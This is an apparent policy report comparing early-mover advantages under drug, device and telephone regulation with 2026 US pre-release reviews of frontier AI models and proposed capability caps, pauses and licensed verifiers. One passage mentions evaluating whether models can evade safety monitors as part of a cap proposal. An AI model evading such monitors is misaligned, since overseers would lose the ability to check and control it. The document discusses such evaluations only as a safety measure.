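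Both studies compare applicants who were all subject to the approval rule, and they show who gains from the order of applications. They do not compare companies that were selling before approval regulation began with companies that arrived afterwards. The effect on the earlier companies, which are this report's early movers, depends on whether the rule makes them apply at all.

### An old exemption that newcomers could use

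When Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976, thousands of products were already on sale. Congress let most of them stay on the market and allowed a new device to be sold without full approval if its maker could show that it was "substantially equivalent" to one of them. Makers of later devices could use these newer ones for comparison. Under this law, Elm could have pointed to Cedar's product and asked for similar treatment, whereas under the European exemption for high-risk AI, Cedar's exemption does not help Elm.

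Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of device makers in which the equivalence route cost $24 million on average and took about ten months. Full approval cost $75 million on average and took much longer. Companies already selling before 1976 paid neither amount to stay on the market, so newcomers faced a barrier even in the narrow sense, but the equivalence route cut that cost by about two-thirds.

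Rogers studied established types of device, such as soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from full approval to the equivalence route. The number of companies entering with their first device rose tenfold compared with similar types that the FDA had not moved. Entry by companies that already sold other devices rose fourfold. Small companies with little experience of regulation increased their innovation the most.

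Device makers couldn't easily predict when the FDA would make these changes, so the changes are more likely to have caused the increase. But the FDA chose devices with a record of use in the market, and the same relaxation might not be safe for a technology without one. There were also few entrants under full approval, which makes a tenfold increase easier to reach.

Prices didn't measurably fall after these changes, but the prices of medical procedures that use simpler devices, such as ventilator tubing, fell by 25 percent when the FDA dropped even the equivalence requirement. Customers seem to have gained cheaper products where devices were nearly identical and more new designs where devices differed more.

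The equivalence route has a serious safety problem. A new device may resemble an older one that resembles a still older one, and the original may never have gone through a proper trial. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the route was not enough to establish safety. Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries and deaths when devices moved to it. That is reassuring, but injuries are rare, so a small increase for a single kind of device would be hard to detect.

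The route also favors devices that resemble existing ones. For many years a markedly new device started in the strictest class, whatever its risk, while a slight variation on an old one could take the cheaper route. Since 1997 makers of new devices have been able to ask for a lower class. Even so, companies still have a reason to develop devices similar to those already on the market, whose designs partly reflect what happened to be on sale in 1976.

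### Colchicine: ending an exemption created a monopoly

Colchicine, a gout treatment, was one of a group of drugs that had been on sale before the FDA gained its powers and that the agency had never formally approved. Several companies sold it for about 9 cents a pill. In 2006 the FDA began a program to review such drugs, on the grounds that they deserved as much scrutiny as new ones, according to NEJM Clinician. URL Pharma responded by running trials of colchicine.

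The FDA approved Colcrys, URL Pharma's version of colchicine, in 2009. Harvard Medical School describes the main trial as a small study that compared different doses. The company received seven years of exclusive rights under an American law that rewards drugs for rare diseases, because it had also won approval for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease. It then sued the other sellers. In a June 2010 article quoted in MedRants' *How the government bent the cost curve in the wrong direction*, the doctors Aaron Kesselheim and Daniel Solomon reported that the company had raised the price to $4.85 a pill.

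Some unapproved versions were still on the market at that point, so some patients could still buy the cheap pills. By early 2011 the exclusive rights had taken hold, and most patients had to pay the new price. For someone who took one pill a day, the yearly cost rose from about $33 to $1,770.

The trials had some value, because colchicine is poisonous in large amounts and doctors had prescribed it for decades without good evidence on the best dose. But the information didn't cost much to produce, and patients and insurers paid for it for years. RheumNow, a news site for rheumatologists, quotes an editorial by the pharmacist B. Joseph Guglielmo that calls the result an "unnecessary, long-term cost burden" on the health care system.

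In this case the early movers, which had sold the drug for decades, lost to the company that went through approval first. Removing an exemption treated all companies equally on paper, but only one had done the trials by the time the others had to stop selling. Exclusive rights then kept the other companies from following.

The government had a reason to offer a reward, because proof that an old drug works helps everyone who sells it, so no seller wants to pay for the trials alone. The review after 1962 dealt with this problem differently. The FDA and outside experts judged old drugs by their ingredients, and once they found a drug effective, other companies could file a shorter application to sell it. For colchicine, the government could have paid for the trial itself, split the cost among the sellers, or granted a much shorter exclusive period and given other sellers time to get approval.

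### Who gains when approval arrives late

Suppose a country starts requiring approval for a kind of device that one company already sells, and exempts that company's product. Two newcomers then apply, one after the other. Each has spent $94 million on development and has an annual cost of capital of 11.5 percent. The table uses Stern's average review time for a first device, and her estimates of how much sooner a follower gets approval and how much time published criteria save.

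| Company | Wait before it can sell | Cost of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Already on sale, exempt | None | None |
| First newcomer | 21.5 months | About $20 million |
| Second newcomer | 14.3 months | About $13 million |
| Second newcomer, if the regulator has published its criteria | About 8 months | About $7 million |

Followers do better than the first newcomer, but neither does as well as the exempt company. If the exempt company had no competitors before the rule, it also gets almost two more years alone on the market. The exemption matters more here than under a simple paperwork rule, for two reasons. It spares the early mover the wait as well as the fee, and because the early mover is already selling, the first newcomer has to help the regulator work out what to ask for.

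A government could instead review the existing product first and let its maker keep selling in the meantime, as the FDA did with drugs after 1962. The early mover would then bear the cost of working out how to test such products, and newcomers would apply to a regulator that had already decided what evidence it required. This works best if the regulator publishes its criteria early and lets newcomers rely on what it has learned. However, companies may run fewer trials if competitors can use the results for free, and the regulator may find it hard to reject a product that is already popular.

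Even then, the first approved product could gain an advantage. This would be more likely if the product met an urgent need, because public pressure for a second would drop once people had the first. A much better later product would weaken that effect by giving the regulator a reason to hurry again. Exclusive rights would strengthen the first product's advantage considerably. Under ordinary approval, a follower faces a delay of weeks or months, while URL Pharma's competitors faced seven years.

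## Government review of AI models before release, and limits on capability

No American law requires AI developers to get approval before releasing a model, the way drug makers must before selling a drug. The federal government still delayed models from two leading developers in the summer of 2026. By November, one of those developers was proposing limits on how capable any company's models may become. A rule requiring approval or limiting capability would come late, because the leading developers already have customers and, in some cases, stronger models that they haven't released.

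### From a licensing agency to a voluntary framework

An AI company proposed licensing before the government took it up. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. In September 2025 senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

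Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the government's current role to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" receive it, and help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order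 authorizes a mandatory license or clearance.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice the public lost access altogether. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the models returned on July 1. Meanwhile, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, although Altman had planned to open it to everyone that day. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

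### Why critics call this licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June events together gave the administration a licensing authority's power to stop a sale until it is satisfied, although no single step did. OpenAI agreed to limit its launch two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Axios' *AI+ Government* said the export controls alone had effectively created a licensing regime. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said companies join the framework to stay in the government's "good graces". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after the release.

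Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a new law or some existing power, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. Unlike a drug company that sells without approval, an AI developer that ignores the framework does not break the law. But the June controls rested on separate export powers, and a lawsuit could easily outlast a model's lead over its competitors.

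A developer that refuses a voluntary review risks having to withdraw its model for an unknown length of time, after customers have started to rely on it. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, less than the 30 days a full review takes, but on June 12 Anthropic could not have known that the controls would end in July.

### Whose models the government reviews

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from press reports, because the government had not published it by mid-October. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model is closed-source (its developer keeps the weights private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, and that nobody has clearly defined the last two criteria. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download.

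"State of the art" describes a model's position relative to its competitors. So does "frontier model", which the Center for American Progress defines as one that matches or exceeds today's most advanced models. A relative threshold rises with the leading models, so it does not cover more small companies as computing gets cheaper, as a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would. A company whose new model only matches what the leader sold last year can release it immediately, while the leader's newest model waits for review.

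The published order seems to define the threshold as a set score on a hacking test. If officials keep that score at the level Mythos reached in spring 2026, followers will reach it within a few years and will have to wait as well. Officials may instead raise the score whenever the leaders improve. Outsiders can't tell which they will do, because the threshold is classified.

A company just behind the leader could catch up faster if the government reviews only models that exceed everything on sale, rather than also reviewing those that match the best. Suppose Alder finishes a model on March 1 and launches it on March 31 after a 30-day review, and Birch finishes an equally good model on April 1. Under the narrower rule, Birch can launch that day, which cuts Alder's one-month lead to a day. Under the broader rule, Birch also waits 30 days and launches on May 1, so Alder keeps its month. A reasonable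 safety argument for the broader rule is that Birch's safeguards might be worse than Alder's even if its model is no more capable.

Birch could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, but it would then compete with every cloud company that sold access to the same model. Foreign developers can also use the exemption for open weights, so an American startup with a closed model might wait a month while a Chinese competitor with an open one launches immediately.

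### What a 30-day wait costs

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, must each wait 30 days for government review before releasing a new model. Alder earns $20 billion a year from its existing models, and the new one would raise this to $24 billion. Birch has nothing on sale yet and expects its first model to bring in $100 million in its first year.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost during the wait | $329 million | $8.2 million |
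| Share of that month's sales | 17% | 100% |
| Share of the first year's sales | 1.4% | 8.2% |
| Sales that continue during the wait | $1.6 billion | None |

Alder loses 40 times as much money, but the wait is harder on Birch. If Birch spends $400 million a year, it uses up about $33 million of its investors' money in 30 days without income. Some of that pays for work on its next model, but Birch still has to have the cash.

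Whether the sales are lost or only postponed depends on what ends a model's useful life. Anthropic's Opus releases in 2025 came about three months apart. If a competitor that didn't have to wait overtakes Birch's model 90 days after its planned release, a 30-day review removes a third of the time in which the model would have sold well. Birch would have to earn 50 percent more on each remaining day to make up the loss.

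The table treats this as a rise in the cost of entry in the five-firm model, with the same assumptions as before.

| Days before competitors overtake the model | Share lost to a 30-day wait | Extra earnings needed on each remaining day | Chance of at least one firm fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 33% | 50% | Certain |
| 180 | 17% | 20% | About 63% |
| 365 | 8% | 9% | About 31% |

Birch's paperwork and audits created only about a 2 percent chance of losing a firm. On these assumptions, a month's delay does far more harm than all the compliance costs in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier.

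If the review delays every developer, the competitor's next model also arrives 30 days late, so Birch's model sells for as long as it would have without the review. Birch loses only a month's return on the money it has already spent. At 11.5 percent a year on $1.2 billion, that comes to $11 million, or just under 1 percent, and the chance of losing a firm falls to about 3.5 percent. A review therefore costs a delayed developer much less when its competitors are delayed equally.

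Developers can also use the time for their own final tests, which further reduces the burden of the wait. But Fortune (2026) reported that the government told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which leaves less work to do during the review. The whole process can also take longer than 30 days, because that period ends when trusted partners get access and the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly 12 days after its limited launch.

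### Secret rules and personal contact

A published rule that exempted followers and put leaders through a short review would help newcomers catch up. Secrecy makes catching up harder, because Birch can't plan for a rule it hasn't read. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials will share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate", and that companies want to know early whether the models they are building will be covered. Alder has staff in Washington who can ask, while a startup may not have anyone with a security clearance.

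The White House showed the framework to selected companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation remained uninformed and that nobody knew who the trusted partners would be. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that the secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories and that the preview had largely left out smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Fortune (2026), however, reported that the attendees included "a variety of smaller companies" along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

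FDA reviews of one kind of heart device became shorter once the agency had published its criteria, so later applicants benefited from the first applicants' reviews. Under the AI framework, what officials learn from reviewing Alder's model stays with Alder and the officials. Birch's review might still go faster because the officials will have more experience, but Birch can't prepare for it.

Contact with officials doesn't always help a company. Anthropic was among the best-connected developers in the country when the government forced its models off the market. Transformer links this to a long feud over Anthropic's insistence on limits to military use of its models. Both companies whose releases the government is known to have held up were early movers, so it is hard to claim that the system has so far protected early movers from newcomers. The Center for American Progress worries more about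 favoritism, since a president could hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through. That would harm competition, but the favored company might be a newcomer.

Tech Policy Press proposes a partial remedy in which officials keep the tests secret but publish a computing or capability threshold, updated over time, so developers know whether they face review. To avoid favoring companies that already know the officials, the framework would also need to offer every developer that asks the same briefing and set a deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, so a dangerous model might get through because reviewers had too little time. Developers could also stop just short of a published threshold, though this matters less if the secret tests can still cover a model below it.

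### Does drug-style approval suit AI?

Daniel Carpenter, whose theory explains why the first drug for a disease may get approval sooner, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that FDA-style approval fits AI poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define when a developer keeps changing a model and other companies build on it. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the worst harms. Harm can also spread from one system to others, and responsibility is divided among the many companies that build and use a model.

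The first of these problems matters for competition. A pill has a fixed formula, so officials can say exactly what they approved. Just Security similarly contrasts a drug compound with a model's billions of parameters. If each substantial update needed a new review, Alder, which updates its model a dozen times a year, would face more reviews than Birch. If approval also covered later updates, Alder could keep improving an approved model while Birch waited for its first approval. The EU's delay for existing models already works much like this second approach.

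Uncertainty about harm makes AI resemble new medical devices more than drugs, so the first applicant might wait longest for approval. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation, but they suggest that governments first learn from lighter rules and better tests, which would delay it. By then there would be more early movers, but the regulator would know better what to require of newcomers. If a catastrophe happened in the meantime, waiting would turn out to have been a very bad decision.

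### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would leave part of this work to verifiers, licensed organizations that developers in its top tier must hire. The market for verification would be small. If six developers each paid $5 million a year and a competent verifier cost $10 million a year to run, the total of $30 million would support three verifiers with two customers each.

A verifier that loses one of two customers loses half its income, so it has a strong reason not to upset either. If a newcomer such as Birch becomes the seventh developer in the tier, its $5 million can't support a fourth verifier. Birch then depends on one of the existing three expanding before its 90-day deadline. Those three may also have learned their methods on the early movers' models, so Birch's assessment may take longer and cost more if it trains or monitors its models in an unusual way.

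Stricter proposals would need even more qualified people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation that places outside evaluators inside laboratories with employee-like access, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Placing ten evaluators at each of six companies would take 60 people, and few people in the field are qualified.

Congress could ease this bottleneck by separating who chooses a verifier from who pays for it. Top-tier developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an official could assign and rotate the verifiers. Verifiers would have to accept any developer on the same terms, with a government team filling in when none had room. Verifiers would no longer fear losing a customer, but they would also have less reason to keep prices down or work quickly, so the official would need some way to replace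 bad ones. Letting verifiers carry out the middle tier's yearly audits would also help by giving them more customers.

### OpenAI's common limits

Reviews delay the release of a model that a company has already built. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that would apply earlier, with developers agreeing not to build models beyond a certain level of capability until they know how to control them. AI leaders had been moving toward this idea since September, when Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles.

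Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Better models have a lower log-perplexity. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7. If the logarithms are natural, that is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers would promise not to cross the limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring their models.

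On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* repeated the call for limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before exceeding each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not specify a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty.

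A limit on a model's loss (its prediction error) per token could stop one company while allowing another with an equally good model to continue. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 910 on the same 1,000-word text. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens, its loss is 0.70 per token. If the other uses 1,820, its loss is 0.50. A limit of 0.68 per token would stop only the second company. OpenAI staff quickly replied that this was easy to adjust for. Measuring loss per word would solve the problem in this example, but developers also measure loss on different texts, so a common limit would need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

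### Anthropic's reply

Four days after OpenAI's statement, Kaplan welcomed the sharing of data but objected to basing a limit on loss, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists models' loss alongside their scores on a broad index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

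A limit based on loss would therefore favor the companies that are best at reinforcement learning. This would probably help early movers, which have had more time and money to develop their methods, though a newcomer with a better method could benefit even more. Kaplan warns that such a limit could also push companies to build smaller models and then train them more heavily, and possibly less safely, afterwards.

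Kaplan prefers to combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working in the laboratories would check the results. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but it would cost more to measure and would need the same scarce auditors as the FRONTIER Act.

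### What a cap does to the order of companies

A cap on capability stops the leader first, which helps followers catch up but also prevents them from moving ahead. Suppose the leader, Alder, has a model that scores 150 and improves by 12 points a year, while a follower, Birch, has one that scores 120 and improves by 18, because copying is easier than discovering. If the cap is 156, Alder reaches it in six months and Birch in two years. Without the cap, Birch would take five years to catch up at those rates, but would then move ahead.

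| Year | Alder, no cap | Birch, no cap | Alder, capped | Birch, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 120 | 150 | 120 |
| 1 | 162 | 138 | 156 | 138 |
| 2 | 174 | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| 5 | 210 | 210 | 156 | 156 |
| 7 | 234 | 246 | 156 | 156 |

With the cap, Birch catches up with Alder in year 2 instead of year 5. This helps competition for the first few years, since customers can choose between two equally good models and the companies have to compete on price. But the cap also keeps them tied in year 7, when Birch would otherwise be 12 points ahead. Alder has more customers and probably more computing power to serve them cheaply, so an equally good model may not be enough for Birch to win them over.

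The table also assumes that the cap lasts. If it ends in year 2, and Alder has spent the time improving its training methods without using them for a bigger model, Alder can jump to 174 while Birch is at 156. That is the same 18-point gap as with no cap. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Anthropic's warning that companies could use the wait in this way. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection and prefers limits on computing power or a delay before developers deploy new models. Equal limits on computing power would remove one of Alder's advantages but not its better algorithms, which can be worth as much as a larger budget.

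Stronger models that a company has already trained but not released may be an even larger problem. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosure, counts three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best model on sale. OpenAI's own chart also included an unreleased model from November. If a cap set that winter let companies keep whatever they had already trained, it would create an exemption like the one for old power plants. Unlike a power plant, though, a model can help develop its successor. Even if Alder could never sell its model, it could use the model to write code and test ideas, while Birch would have to do that work with weaker tools.

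To avoid this, a cap would have to cover a company's internal use of stronger models as well as their sale. Faisal reports that Amodei has proposed part of such a rule. After training a new internal model that advances the frontier, a laboratory would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. The rule would be hard to check without someone inside the laboratory. A one-week wait would hardly affect Alder's lead, while a six-month wait could let Birch catch up.

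How the cap rises is just as important. If each company must prove its own safeguards before it can exceed the cap, Alder will probably finish first because it has a large safety team, and it will have the higher level to itself until Birch finishes. A fairer rule would require the first company to publish the monitoring method that qualified it and let others rely on that method. Companies would then have less reason to fund such research, but that may be acceptable for safety methods, because everyone benefits when they spread and governments could fund some of the work.

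Limits that only some companies accept raise the opposite problem. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November. On a three-month cycle, six weeks is almost half the time between releases. A competitor that keeps training gains those weeks, so voluntary pauses by the leaders, if anything, help followers. This also makes the pauses harder to sustain. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but Mowshowitz replies that at other times it hasn't.

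### Pauses and bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes further, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability, along with systems that show listed warning signs of it, and would pause advanced AI development. A pause could be harder on Birch than a cap, because it might stop Birch before it catches up.

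Suppose a large AI developer, Alder, spends $4 billion a year on training new models and earns $20 billion from selling existing ones. A one-year pause would release it from the race to build the next model, so it could save much of the $4 billion while still earning the $20 billion. A smaller developer, Birch, has $20 million in sales and a half-finished model. If it still has to pay $200 million a year for staff and offices, its investors would have to fund it through a year with nothing new to sell, and some may decide not to.

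Lawmakers could reduce this effect by letting every company train up to the level of the best model already on sale. Birch could then finish its model and compete, but could not surpass Alder until the pause ended. However, more companies would have very capable models, and officials would have more of them to watch. Anyone who thinks the next generation of AI could cause a catastrophe might reasonably prefer a frozen market with three companies to an open one with ten.

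A ban that covered existing models would be unlikely to entrench anyone. The leaders would lose the products that put them ahead, while a newcomer with a weaker, legal model would lose little. The magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that the Sanders-Casar bill would criminalize today's AI. Such a ban would be much harder to pass than one that exempts existing models, because it would take away services that many people already use.

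## Head starts in telephone markets, and how firmly AI customers are held

A review, a cap or an exemption can let one AI company sell while another waits. How much that head start helps depends on whether the customers who sign up during it stay. Mobile telephone companies are a good test because governments decided when each one could start, and often let them start years apart.

### How a head start becomes a lead

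An operator that has a market to itself signs up the customers who will pay the most, usually businesses. Muck also describes several cost advantages in *Five Essays on Scholarly Communication and Mobile Telecommunications*. The early operator can spread the cost of its network over more customers, and it rents antenna sites before prices rise. It also often held frequencies at 900 MHz, where an antenna covers 2.3 to 2.8 times as much ground as one at 1800 MHz, the band many later operators received.

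Charging more for calls to other networks can tie customers to the larger network. Suppose two operators both charge 5 cents a minute for calls between their own customers and 20 cents for calls to the other network. One has 80 percent of all customers and the other has 20 percent. If people call each other at random, the average call costs 8 cents a minute on the large network and 17 cents on the small one. The small operator would have to cut its prices by more than half to match the large one's average.

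Changing operators was also difficult. In the 1990s, European customers who switched usually lost their phone number and might first have to wait out a one- or two-year contract, according to Bijwaard, Janssen and Maasland (2005), in *Early Mover Advantages*. People buying their first phone had neither problem, so a late operator's prospects depended heavily on how many people still had no phone when it arrived.

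### Two licenses in every American city

Cellular telephones were ready for sale in the early 1970s, but nobody could sell the service in the United States until 1983. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, blames the delay on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which could not decide who should run the service. AT&T, which had invented the system, wanted a single license in each area, while would-be competitors wanted the FCC to keep AT&T out. In the early 1980s the FCC settled on two licenses per metropolitan area and reserved one of them for the local telephone company.

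To award the other license, the FCC planned hearings that would compare the applicants' proposals. Because the hearings could have led to drawn-out legal disputes, it encouraged applicants to form partnerships, and it later used lotteries in smaller markets. Meanwhile, the telephone companies typically started service a year or two before their competitors, beginning with Chicago in late 1983.

Hausman writes that by 1996 the later company had significantly more subscribers than the telephone company in numerous areas, because it offered packages that suited customers better. Slow adoption probably helped it too. Only about 16 percent of Americans used a cell phone at the end of 1996, 13 years after the first launch, so the great majority of customers chose a company when both were selling.

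The late companies could also resell the telephone company's service until their own networks were ready, and most of their customers didn't realize whose network they were using. This let the companies build a customer base and a brand during the period when they were supposedly shut out.

Hausman gives no market shares for individual cities, and in a related FCC case he testified for local telephone companies, the group that had received the head start. The claim that the head start did no harm therefore calls for some caution. There is less reason to doubt that many late companies overtook early ones, because competitors could easily have disproved that claim if it were false.

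Having only two sellers probably hurt customers more than the order in which the two started. Between 1989 and 1993, the cheapest plan for 160 minutes a month ranged from $55 in Buffalo to $125 in New York. Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, call it well established that mobile companies had market power, meaning they could charge more than a competitive market would allow. In the entry model above, two sellers charge twice as much as five.

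### What it costs to make everyone wait

In Boston and Washington, regulators held back the telephone company until its competitor was ready. This removed the head start but left people in both cities waiting for a service the telephone company could already provide.

Hausman values such a delay by starting from the price at which nobody would buy the service. He uses the gap between that price and the actual one to estimate how much customers gain from being able to buy it. For cellular service in 1994, he put this gain at $24 billion to $50 billion a year. He then estimated that Americans lost $16.7 billion in 1983 alone because the service was not already established, assuming it would have cost 50 percent more than in 1994 and attracted half as many people. For the whole delay of seven to ten years, his estimate is close to $100 billion.

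These figures look high. Gruber and Verboven report that the first cellular phones cost about $3,000 and were so heavy that people mounted them in cars, so half of 1994's demand seems a lot to expect in 1983. But even a tenth of Hausman's lowest figure would be a loss of $1.7 billion a year, and a government would need strong evidence of lasting harm to competition before imposing a cost like that to keep competitors even.

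Voice mail is a second example. In 1981 AT&T asked to offer it through the ordinary telephone network. The FCC refused, fearing that AT&T would subsidize the service from its local monopoly. It expected other companies to provide voice mail, but even with AT&T kept out, they never did so for households and small businesses. The local telephone companies introduced it in 1990, five to seven years later than they otherwise would have, and by 1994 it was worth about $1.27 billion a year to customers.

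### What later licenses were worth in Europe

European governments issued mobile licenses one or two at a time over more than a decade, which makes their markets a harsher test than the American ones. Bijwaard and colleagues followed 61 operators in 16 countries from 1990 to 2004. These companies could enter only when a government offered a license, so their timing is a weaker sign of their quality than in most industries, where a late entrant may have chosen to wait or may be less capable.

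In its first month, a new operator attracted about 4 percent of the people buying their first phone. After two years, it had attracted roughly a quarter of those who had bought a first phone since its launch. By then its network covered more of the country, and people had heard of it.

Market shares rose quickly and then leveled off, so Bijwaard and colleagues estimated the level that each operator would eventually reach. For a typical country, their formula is

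long-run share = e^(−2.1 − 0.307p − 2.351p² + 1.333H),

where p is the share of the population that already had a mobile phone when the operator entered. H is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration, rescaled so that a monopoly scores 1. The table applies the formula to a sequence of entries that the paper uses as an illustration.

| Order of entry after the pioneer | People who already had a phone | Concentration at entry | Long-run share |
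|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 1.00 | 45% |
| Second | 22% | 0.58 | 22% |
| Third | 40% | 0.38 | 12% |
| Fourth | 53% | 0.29 | 8% |

Each newcomer ends up with roughly half to two-thirds of the previous one's share. The formula doesn't lower an operator's share when another enters after it, so the shares in the column would leave the pioneer with little more than a tenth of the market. The formula is better for comparing newcomers than for forecasting.

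The formula also helps separate the effect of entering late from the effect of crowding. The predicted share falls from 22 percent for the second entrant to 12 percent for the third. The rise in phone ownership alone would have lowered it to 16 percent, and the increase in crowding alone to 17 percent. About half of the drop therefore comes from the customers the third operator missed, and the rest from having more competitors, which would have been true even if all of them had started on the same day.

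A delay early in a market's life reduces an operator's share only slightly. An operator that enters when 20 percent of people have phones, instead of 10 percent, can expect a share of about 18 percent instead of 20. One that enters at 70 percent can expect 5 percent. Delay matters only because more customers choose a rival in the meantime. This fits the American case, where the telephone companies' lead of a year or two came when hardly anyone had a phone.

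Proximus, a Belgian operator and early mover, commissioned the original research and supplied the data. It had little to gain from a finding that early movers have a clear advantage, so its involvement probably did not produce that result.

### A second study, with better data

Muck and Heimeshoff (2012), in *First mover advantages in mobile telecommunications*, extended the same model to 90 later operators in 33 OECD countries, most of them rich, from 1990 to 2008. They had monthly figures throughout, whereas Bijwaard and colleagues estimated the months before 1998 from yearly data. They also allowed an operator's long-run share to fall when another company entered.

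They also find that each additional competitor hurts a newcomer. They discuss only the direction of the effects, but their formula implies that having one more operator already in the market lowers a newcomer's long-run share by about a quarter, if concentration stays the same. In almost every country, the first operator to follow the pioneer ended up larger than those that came later.

Bijwaard and colleagues found that newcomers reached their long-run share faster when many people were buying phones. Muck and Heimeshoff found the opposite, and concluded that pioneers were attracting most of the new customers. Muck and Heimeshoff had better data, but the two models are similar and gave opposite results, so neither result is very secure.

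Muck and Heimeshoff also found that entering too early can hurt, because the first companies have to spend heavily to persuade people to try the product. They estimate that the best time to enter is when about 22 percent of the population uses it. Muck's suggestion that governments should therefore wait before licensing more operators seems like poor advice. By the same estimates, an operator that enters at 5 percent ends up only about 9 percent smaller than one that enters at 22 percent, for example with a market share of 20 percent instead of 22. Waiting would also leave customers with one fewer company to choose from in the meantime.

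### Late licenses or old monopolies?

The first mobile operator was often the national telephone monopoly, which already had a famous name, shops across the country and buildings where it could put antennas. Jakopin and Klein (2012), in *First-mover and incumbency advantages in mobile telecommunications*, studied 191 operators in 49 countries and found that being first and being the old monopoly were each associated with larger market shares and better financial results. Some of the apparent advantage of an early license probably came from owning the telephone network.

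Greece is the clearest case. Two companies started there in July 1993, and the third, Cosmote, came years later. Cosmote belonged to the national telephone company, could sell through that company's 470 shops, and offered much simpler prices. It was the market leader within three years of its launch.

Regulators also had some influence. Bijwaard and colleagues' formula predicts that an operator entering at the same stage of the market would get a share of about 21 percent in Austria, Ireland or Portugal and about 9 percent in Sweden. They suggest that stronger regulators may explain the gap, although countries also differ in many other ways.

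The most common remedy was number portability, which lets customers keep their phone number when they change companies. A 2007 study of 61 European operators, included in Muck's review, found that late companies could take customers from the pioneer more easily where numbers were portable. Roaming rights let a newcomer's customers use an older network in places where the newcomer had no antennas yet.

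Regulators could also adjust the fee that one network charges another for completing a call. Suppose the fee is 10 cents a minute for everyone, and completing a call costs the pioneer 6 cents a minute and the newcomer 10. The pioneer earns 4 cents on every minute that the newcomer's customers spend calling its network. If the regulator cuts the pioneer's fee to 6 cents, that profit disappears and the newcomer can offer cheaper calls. However, such a rule protects companies because their costs are high, so a newcomer may become less eager to reduce them.

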